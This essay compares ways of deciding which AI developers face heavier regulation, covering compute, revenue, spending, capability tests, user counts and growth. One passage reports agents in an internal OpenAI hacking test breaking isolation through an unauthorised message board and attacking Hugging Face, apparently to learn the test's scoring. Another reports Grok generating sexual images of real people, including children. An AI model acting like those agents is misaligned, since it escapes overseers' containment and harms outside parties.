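- a market valuation above $10 billion
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in AI revenue
- training compute above 10^26 FLOP
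- more than 500 employees working on AI

It then adds a separate requirement about what the developer's systems can do.

President Biden's 2023 executive order and a later export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, both set thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would override state and local laws on AI model development for three years. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it when the California bills appeared.

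### Training compute

Developers plan their training runs, so they can tell in advance whether a compute test will apply. When California's technology department reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell this in advance. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the other criteria include how simple a test is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

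Compute was also a reasonable guide to a model's capability when legislators first adopted it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining then accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and that more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. The link has weakened because developers now get much of their improvement from other methods. They use one model to write training material for another, or distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, to teach models to reason through problems.

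The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and the policy analyst Dean Ball think training compute is a poor basis for regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons before it answers. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Such models also do better when they have longer to think, and training compute doesn't include that extra computation. It also doesn't measure what dozens or hundreds of small models can do together.

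Training compute is also harder to calculate than it looks. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate the training data. The model crosses the threshold only if the second figure counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count failed runs and learning that continues after release. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't settle these cases. A developer near the threshold could choose the accounting that suits it, and a regulator would have to examine its training records to challenge that choice.

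A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. Computing gets cheaper, so developers well behind the leaders can afford to cross the threshold. Better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when California passed SB 53, in September 2025, would take only about 10^25 by the end of 2026. The law would then cover some developers whose models are harmless and miss newer models as capable as those it was written for.

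*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an early defence of using training compute, recommended that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics. The three states have added a revenue test, but this narrows the law because the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Some leading models need relatively little compute. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes compute used for reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure.

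In March 2025, six months before SB 53 passed, Willison (2025) published a note in which Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, so legislators could reasonably have expected the leading developers to cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold soon.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because one model above the compute threshold is enough. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov reads the disclosure as consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. But SB 53 requires release reports only for new or substantially modified frontier models, and the safety framework also applies only to frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP without having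 to publish a report on it. It may publish one anyway, but the law was meant to make such reports mandatory.

A competitor with $35 billion in revenue could still avoid the laws entirely if all its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, because it would not be a frontier developer. It would not even have to report incidents, and Illinois's audit would not apply because only large frontier developers need one.

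New York's amendments widened this gap. The original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, even if the smaller model used little compute itself. The amended one dropped that provision, so a developer can spend 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a model it never releases, distil it, and sell the result without a release report. (It would remain a frontier developer because of the first model, and would owe the state its summaries of internal risk if it was large enough.)

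The disclosure also shows that outsiders have trouble verifying compute. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series and now thinks several of those models were probably below 10^26, which would make the guess at least three times too high for them. A regulator without access to the training records would have much the same difficulty.

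Forecasts of how many models would cross the lines have a related problem, because checking them depends on estimates of the kind that proved too high for Claude. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's line by the end of 2028, which is still two years away. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The larger worry is that people could be wrongly reassured if fewer models than expected exceed 10^26 FLOP, since the reason may be that developers have become more efficient.

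A lower threshold would fix some of this. At 10^25 FLOP, the state laws would cover models trained with a tenth of the compute they now require, but that could mean perhaps hundreds of models by 2028. Requiring a short report on each model would still be tolerable, but requiring a yearly audit of each developer would be excessive. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, the lower threshold would also be as out of date in 15 months as the higher one is now.

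### Revenue

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argues for measuring a developer's size by revenue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025). The firm has a financial interest in rules that exempt the start-ups it invests in, but its argument has some merit.

Appenzeller and Perault object first to thresholds based on training cost. One company may pretrain a model for $40 million and publish it, and another may spend $10 million refining it. It isn't clear whether the second company's model cost $10 million or $50 million, and that company may have no way to know what the first one spent. Their example is a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made by training Meta's Llama on reasoning examples. The final run probably cost under $1,000, but counting all the research behind it at both companies would bring the figure closer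 to $1 billion.

They also argue that a start-up may need to spend $100 million on research just to compete, so a cost threshold at that level would class it with the largest developers. Revenue comes later, once a company has customers, and gives it money for lawyers and auditors. Fixed compliance costs then take a smaller share of its income. Revenue also fits California's criteria well, because a developer knows last year's figure before it starts training, the test is simple, and accountants can check the result.

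Those criteria are mostly about convenience, however, and revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The main objection to using revenue comes from Appenzeller and Perault's own account of the industry, in which small teams raise large sums to build costly models before they have much to sell. A company can finish a dangerous model while its revenue is still close to zero. It may never have much revenue if it gives the model away or uses it only for its own research. Under the three state laws, such a company would owe only a basic release report and incident reports, and only if it crossed the compute line.

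A company could also try to keep its revenue down by splitting itself up or booking sales elsewhere. The state laws partly prevent this by counting affiliates' revenue. Covering the wrong companies is less of a problem under these laws, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales is covered only if it also trains a frontier model. If the laws used revenue alone, legislators would have to find another way to exclude the chain.

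Some of the revenue thresholds that Appenzeller and Perault discuss are very high. They suggest that legislators might borrow the $550 billion cutoff from a bill in Congress about large technology platforms. They also mention a Texas proposal for a $100 billion threshold, which they expect would still distinguish start-ups from large companies. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about a third of the Texas figure, so either threshold would have put one of the world's leading AI developers in the same category as a start-up with no customers. A Colorado proposal for $5 million, which they reject, is too low and would cover many start-ups. California's $500 million is a much more reasonable compromise, although legislators chose it by bargaining over the bill, not by estimating risk.

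### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, and select them by how much they spend. As an illustration, they set the threshold at $1 billion spent on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned for the current one. They suggest that a law could instead count only spending on computing power, or combine a spending test with a compute test.

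American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it leaves the factory. In much of finance, they regulate the institution instead, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank. A widely used AI system faces new attacks all the time, and whether it stays safe depends on how the company responds.

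Some risks don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a training method that lets a rival state build powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. A company might quietly abolish the committee that can stop a release. Rules about the company could cover these events, which rules about models above a given size would miss.

Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when a changed model counts as a new one. The state laws require a report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, so lawyers must decide whether a new tool or a month of further training is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and between those reports whenever it makes a decision likely to increase risk considerably, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

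Spending, a middle ground between compute and revenue, tracks a developer's whole effort to reach the frontier, including staff and failed experiments as well as the final training run. It would have covered a company that trained a leading model for tens of millions of dollars if the research behind that model cost billions. It would also cover a rich laboratory with no customers, which a revenue test would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the list of leading companies and their budgets changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often.

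Companies could still try to avoid a threshold based on AI research spending, perhaps by dividing research among several subsidiaries. But courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and bankruptcy law, and so few companies spend $1 billion on AI research that an attempt would be conspicuous. Companies could less noticeably describe frontier research as something else. The sample definition covers activity aimed at models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks", and a large technology company could probably argue that some of its spending was for search or advertising. Outsiders would also find research spending harder to check than revenue, because company accounts rarely separate one kind of research from another.

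Start-ups that raise billions before they sell anything would be covered, and Andreessen Horowitz would presumably object to that. But a company that can spend $1 billion on research can afford the $3 million test from the earlier example, which would cost 0.3% of its research budget.

Developers that spend too little to be covered are a harder problem. Models well behind the frontier may eventually be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for that case. If only a few companies behind the frontier could build such models, a second set of rules might cover those companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan have more confidence in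 protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They still want special rules for the largest developers, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

### Measured capability

Compute, revenue and spending are all proxies for what a model can do, which a regulator could try to measure directly. A law could apply heavier duties to any developer whose model scored above a set level on a hacking test, regardless of the model's cost or the developer's size.

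The drawback is that somebody has to run the test first, and the results arrive after much of the training is over. A developer therefore can't know in advance which rules will apply to it. A low score also doesn't prove that an ability is absent. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly worry that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. They also point out that experts disagree about which abilities or tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them, and that much of the purpose of regulating is to find out.

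Part of the answer is to make the duty to test depend on something the developer can't easily avoid, such as compute or spending, and to base any further duties on the results. The developer would then have to test, but it could still test poorly. Using an outside tester would help prevent this.

Choosing a test that lasts is also difficult. Ho and colleagues note that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, after which a threshold on those benchmarks no longer distinguishes between them. Their statistical method puts many benchmarks on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. A regulator could use such a scale to define the frontier as, for example, every model within a certain distance of the best one. That threshold would move as models improve, unlike a fixed number of FLOP. But the scale would still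 measure general ability, so a model with a middling score might be unusually good at biology.

Developers have proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each laboratory would commit not to pass a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods that a count of FLOP leaves out, but it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that made o1 better at mathematics and code. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

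### Different measures for different duties

The next table applies the tests to five hypothetical developers. Several are awkward cases, and most real frontier companies would look more like the first row.

| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly research spending | Model can carry out serious cyberattacks | State laws | EU compute line | $1bn spending line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
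| Established leader | 3 × 10^26 | $20bn | $10bn | Yes | All duties | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient rival | 6 × 10^25 | $5bn | $3bn | Yes | No duties | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory without a product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5bn | Yes | Basic duties | Covered | Covered |
| A dozen people | 5 × 10^24 | $2m | $20m | Yes | No duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Latecomer | 1.2 × 10^26 | $700m | $300m | No | All duties | Covered | Not covered |

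The state laws do worst here because they apply their heavier duties to the harmless latecomer and exempt the efficient rival, whose model can carry out serious attacks. If those duties applied to developers that passed *either* test, rather than only to those that passed both, they would cover the rival and the laboratory. But that change would also bring in the supermarket chain, so the revenue test would have to count only revenue from AI, as the ballot initiative's does.

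No single measure suits every duty. Compute is good enough for deciding who must notify a regulator and run a light test, because both duties cost little and a false alarm does little harm. The compute threshold should be low and revised every year. Research spending is a better measure for duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting its research from theft. The results of the light tests should decide who runs the expensive ones. Revenue is most useful for deciding who pays for regulation. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, provide for fees on large developers to cover that cost.

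This arrangement would cover every developer in the table except the group of a dozen people. Any compute or spending threshold low enough to include them would also include thousands of harmless projects. A $100,000 light test would cost them 5% of a year's revenue, and they wouldn't be required to run it. California's legislators anticipated this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

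## When does reach matter more than size?

The three state laws can also miss a company whose model is ordinary but that has very many users, or users who are unusually easy to hurt. The EU and the UK deal with such companies partly by counting users. Counting works reasonably well for a public chatbot, but it is of little use for a model that anyone can copy or one that only its developer uses.

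### Why harm rises with the number of users

The expected harm from ordinary use is the number of users times the chance that the product seriously harms any one of them times the severity of that harm. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice seriously injures one user in ten million each month. It would injure about one person every ten months if it had a million users, and 100 people a month if it had a billion, even if the model had not changed and the company had hired nobody.

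The benefits also grow with the number of users, so being popular doesn't make a chatbot a worse product. But precautions become cheaper per user. The $3 million test from the earlier example costs $3 per user at a company with a million users and 0.3 cents at a company with a billion.

This multiplication assumes that the chance of harm stays the same as the product spreads. The chance could fall, because a company with more users hears about faults sooner. It could also rise if later users know less about the technology and trust it more. On a social network, a model can harm people who have never used it, such as someone whose photograph a user asks it to alter.

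User numbers are a poorer guide to catastrophes. Suppose one person in ten million would use a model for a devastating attack and succeed. The chance that a random group of users includes at least one such person is about 10% for a million users, 63% for ten million and nearly 100% for 100 million. Growing from 100 million users to a billion hardly changes that chance, although it raises the expected number of attackers. Attackers also look for whichever model will help them, so they aren't a random sample of people. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore be dangerous with only 5,000 users.

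### Vulnerable users

Some users are much easier to hurt than others, so a better calculation estimates the harm to each group separately and adds the results. The next table compares two hypothetical chatbots, assuming that each one seriously harms one adult user in ten million every month and that minors are 20 times as likely to be harmed.

| | General chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
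| Adult users | 98 million | 4 million |
| Users under 18 | 2 million | 6 million |
| Adults harmed per month | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Minors harmed per month | 4 | 12 |
| Total harmed per month | 13.8 | 12.4 |

The companion chatbot has a tenth as many users as the general chatbot but does nearly as much harm. It would do more harm if minors were over 23.5 times as likely as adults to be harmed. Nobody knows the actual ratio, which must depend on the product. A teenager who asks a chatbot for help with algebra is at less risk than one who confides in a companion chatbot every evening.

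### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and it became popular with teenagers. In late 2025, it had about 20 million monthly users worldwide, and the company said fewer than a tenth were under 18. That could still mean nearly two million children, and the true number could be higher because some children lie about their age.

In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases. The settlements don't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths.

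Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will continue and that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

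Size would have been a bad guide to how much assessment this company needed. Its revenue was far below California's $500 million threshold, and it had too few users to reach the EU's threshold of 45 million even if they had all lived there. The company needed to find out how its characters responded to a distressed 14-year-old, though it probably didn't need an expensive test of whether they could help with biological weapons. Testers posing as teenagers could have started checking those responses for very little money. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for such testing, because they come after the harm and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay.

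### The rules that count users

The EU's Digital Services Act covers search engines and online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must adjust this figure if the population changes by 5% or more, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that these services were chosen because those with the widest reach have the most potential to affect their users.

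A service above the user threshold must assess its systemic risks at least once a year. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also requires an assessment before the company launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Each assessment must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, so the number of users determines who has to do one but not how thorough it should be. The weak point is that the company makes the first judgement about whether a new feature is likely to have a critical impact.

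The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market because of a model's reach or the harm it could do. The Commission can designate a model below the Act's compute threshold as posing systemic risk after weighing a list of criteria. One is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no figure. Passing 10,000 business users is evidence for designating a model but does not by itself decide the outcome.

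Britain's Online Safety Act requires all of the more than 100,000 services it covers, whatever their size, to deal with illegal content. The largest, identified by user thresholds, also go on a register and have additional duties, such as transparency reporting. The table gives the user numbers in all three laws.

| Law | Who counts | Line | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Yearly risk assessments, independent audits and other duties |
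| EU AI Act | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | Presumption of high impact through reach |
| UK Online Safety Act, Category 1 | Monthly UK users of a service that recommends content | 34 million, or 7 million if users can also forward or share posts | Additional duties |
| UK Online Safety Act, Category 2A | Monthly UK users of a general search engine | 7 million | Additional duties |
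| UK Online Safety Act, Category 2B | Monthly UK users of a service with direct messages | 3 million | Additional duties |

### Small but risky services

The communications regulator Ofcom, which enforces the UK law, cannot put a small service on the register, however dangerous it is. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explain that the government set the thresholds and that they depend only on a service's users, functions and characteristics. The "small but risky" services that Ofcom worries about are typically used by no more than about 1% of the UK population each month, according to Ofcom (2025). That is roughly 700,000 people, far below even the 3 million threshold.

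Ofcom handles these services through the duties that apply to everyone. In *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to the Secretary of State* (Dawes, 2024), its chief executive told the government that high-risk services would have to take greater precautions even if they were small. She gave the example of file-sharing sites, which criminals often use to exchange images of child abuse. Under Ofcom's draft codes, even small file-sharing sites would have to compare uploads with a database of known abuse images. By contrast, Ofcom's *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act* says that the regulator will usually give small, low-risk services a chance to fix a problem before it takes formal action.

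When Ofcom decides where to concentrate its staff, it considers how many people use a service, how serious the harm can be and whether the users are especially vulnerable. It also considers whether problems keep happening and how the company responds when somebody finds a risk. *Making life safer online* (Griffiths, 2026) cites Ofcom's investigation of a suicide forum that was linked to more than 100 deaths in the UK but had too few users to meet any sensible user threshold.

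Ofcom set up a taskforce for small but risky services in 2024. Its *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) reports that by August 2026, two sites that host graphic violence had introduced age checks after Ofcom intervened, and seven others had blocked visitors from the UK. Nine sites is few after two years, although most of the 100,000 services don't need this kind of attention. Some visitors can also get around a block by disguising their location.

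This approach suits a company like Character.AI better than a single high threshold does, because duties begin with the first user. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other, so some chatbots fall outside it. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law at the end of April 2026, gives the government power to bring more of them in.

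### ChatGPT's designation

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that it was the first AI chatbot to come under the act's heaviest duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

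OpenAI reported 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, but that figure covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people know ChatGPT through its chat function, which doesn't necessarily search. The designation doesn't appear to separate the two functions, and it is unclear how far the new duties will apply to chat.

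Britain has a similar problem. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists ChatGPT Search, and a footnote adds that Ofcom has made no finding that the additional duties cover the whole chatbot. A teenager who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts without prompting a search may get no benefit from the additional duties in either place. Regulators have counted the users of search, the part of ChatGPT most like an older technology, but the worst harm may happen elsewhere.

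The DSA could cover chat through its requirement that a company assess its service's "related systems" as well as the service itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. An investigation of the social network X may show how broadly the term applies.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into X, a large social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to figures cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Because Grok was built into X, the images could spread without anyone leaving the site.

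The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding features with a critical impact (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom began its own investigation the same month.

X already had far more than 45 million users in the EU, so it had a clear duty to assess its risks. Yet Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. She concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. In one report, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

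Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, which is 28 million to 42 million users per team member. The user figure is rough, and other staff presumably did some safety work, but the company would look understaffed even if the ratio were ten times better.

The outcomes so far are mixed. xAI announced restrictions on image generation in January, but in June dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok's website, according to a Wired investigation reported in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner found the same month that the Grok deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes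 violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). The EU case was still open on 3 December, more than ten months after it began.

The EU has fined X €120 million under the DSA after a two-year investigation, but for other breaches, including the design of its blue checkmarks. X is now challenging the fine in court with the US government's support, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

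X isn't the only company whose risk assessment has failed to satisfy a regulator. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026) describes how the regulator thought an assessment from Snap, the maker of Snapchat, misrepresented the risks of illegal content, and gave the company a final chance to respond before a formal investigation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a preliminary finding, reached on 3 December, that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. The Commission could eventually fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it opened the proceedings in April 2024, and an AI developer can release several new models in the time such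 a case takes.

### When nobody can count the users

Nobody can count a model's users once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and pass on copies. Download figures are a poor substitute for user numbers, since one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company's millions of customers.

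The developer also can't recall an open-weight model. xAI could restrict Grok because people were using it on xAI's computers. If xAI had published the image generator's weights, new restrictions would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

Users can also change such a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses companies and individuals who modify somebody else's model, for example by training it further. They can raise the risk, even by accident, by making the model more capable or weakening its safeguards. If the original developer trained the model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, somebody else could train it to answer them.

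A developer that publishes its model's weights has to do most of its risk assessment beforehand. It should test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and assume that anyone who wants the model will get it. Not every open model needs heavy testing, though. A small model that drafts dentists' letters would be fairly harmless even if a million people had copies.

### Suppliers behind other companies' products

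Some developers sell access to a model that other companies build into their own products. The developer can count the requests it receives, but it may not know how many people they come from or how old those people are. The company that runs the product knows more than the developer about its users, but less about the model.

The AI Act's test of 10,000 business users is an attempt to account for reach, but it counts a bank and a self-employed accountant equally. A supplier with 300 business customers, each serving 100,000 people, could reach 30 million people and still fall far below the threshold, while a supplier with 12,000 one-person businesses as customers could exceed it. Regulators would learn more if suppliers also reported the volume of requests and asked their largest customers how many people, including how many minors, use the finished products.

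Dividing the duties between the two companies is harder. A supplier can't foresee every product that customers will build, and a customer may lack the access it needs to find the model's faults. Williams and colleagues expect governments will have to make the original developers reduce the risks from later changes to their models. They would add voluntary guidance for everyone, and reserve direct rules for companies whose modifications could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems right for most products, because too many companies modify models to inspect them all. A company that turns a general model into a companion for teenagers is a good candidate for an exception, since it knows who its users are and chose to attract them.

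### Models without public users

A developer can also cause harm with a model that has no customers. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

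California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on that claim.

User numbers would not have measured this risk, because the victim was not a user. Better measures for internal models are how many agents run at once, which computers they can reach, and how long they work before a person checks on them. In California, a frontier developer's duty to report on internal use depends on its revenue, so one with $400 million in sales could run as many agents as OpenAI did without sending the state a summary of the risks.

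## How can assessment keep up with rapid growth?

Fast growth may justify closer scrutiny for two reasons. An assessment goes out of date sooner at a company that is growing quickly, and the growth may itself be a sign that the company's controls are falling behind. The first reason follows mostly from arithmetic, but the second needs evidence, most of which comes from banks.

### How growth changes the sums

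Suppose the chatbot that seriously injures one user in ten million each month has 10 million users on 1 January. An assessment that ignores growth predicts 12 injuries over the year. If the number of users grows tenfold at a steady pace, there will be about 47. If it doubles, there will be about 17.

An assessor with a growth forecast could have made this correction on a spreadsheet. Changes in who uses the chatbot, and for what, are harder to allow for. The first 10 million users might be mostly programmers, and the next 90 million might include nurses and schoolchildren. Multiplying January's figures won't show how the chatbot responds to schoolchildren. The developer can redo the sums every month with almost no effort, but it needs new tests when the new users differ from the old ones.

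### Does fast growth predict trouble at banks?

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, used four decades of data on 664 listed US banks. They sorted the banks by their loan growth over three years, then followed their share prices for the next three. Shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks did more than 12 percentage points worse than shares in the slowest-growing quarter.

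A bank can lend more by charging too little for risky loans, and the loans take a few years to go bad. At first, the fast-growing banks that Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied looked healthier than the slow-growing ones, earning more on their assets and setting aside less money for loan losses. Three years later, both comparisons had reversed, and the gap in return on assets was about a fifth of the average return. Stock analysts had been too optimistic about the fast growers. The pattern held when the researchers left out recession years, and the bad loans came mainly from the banks' own lending rather than from loans acquired by buying other banks.

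The study can't establish why this happened. The bankers may have been overoptimistic, loan officers may have taken risks that their managers couldn't see, or executives may have known about the risks and hidden them. Whatever the reason, the banks' own estimates of their losses were too low when the banks were growing fastest.

US regulators already charge some banks for growing quickly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects customers' deposits and collects premiums from banks according to their risk of failure. The FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) set out a formula for established small banks, which generally have less than $10 billion in assets. The formula raises a bank's premium if its assets grew by more than 10% in a year, excluding growth through mergers. About three in ten small banks grew faster than that between 1985 and 2014.

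Some bankers objected that a bank may grow quickly for harmless reasons, such as the failure of a competitor, and suggested using examiners' ratings of particular risks instead. When the FDIC replaced growth with the suggested ratings in its model, they did not help predict failure. Other bankers wanted the charge to apply only to banks that also relied heavily on brokered deposits, which middlemen move around in search of high interest rates. When the FDIC tested that version on the years around the 2008 financial crisis, it was worse at identifying the banks that failed within three years.

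The bankers did win one concession. The original proposal would have charged for any growth above zero, according to an FDIC memo (2016). The ABA Banking Journal (2016) reported that the FDIC expected 93% of small banks to pay less than before under the final rule as a whole, and 7% to pay more.

The two sets of evidence don't fully agree. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that growth in assets other than loans did not predict poor returns, whereas the FDIC charges for growth in all assets. They studied different outcomes, and a bank's shares can do badly for years without the bank failing. But both found that fast growth was an early sign of trouble, and the FDIC found that it gave examiners information they didn't already have.

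### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. They had asked for another $100 billion by the next day, when California's regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank, had supervised it, and concluded in a review published seven weeks after the closure that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew.

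The Federal Reserve supervised banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets fairly lightly, and larger ones more closely. Until July 2018, the closer supervision had begun at $50 billion. The Federal Reserve found that raising the threshold to $100 billion delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

Meanwhile, supervisors spent less time on the bank as it grew. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), gives 7,919 supervisory hours for 2019 and 6,872 for 2020, while assets rose from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion. That is a fall from about 113 hours per billion dollars of assets to fewer than 69. The recommendation from a computer model designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets was even lower. Supervisors also cancelled five examinations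 during the pandemic, when they classed the bank as low risk.

Closer supervision was slow to start after the bank became big enough to require it. Its assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, but the legal test used a four-quarter average, which didn't reach that level until June 2021. The new supervisory team was not fully staffed until August 2022. By then, the bank had grown from about $161 billion to $211 billion. Some of the stricter rules also had long transition periods, and the Federal Reserve would not have run its first stress test of the bank until 2024.

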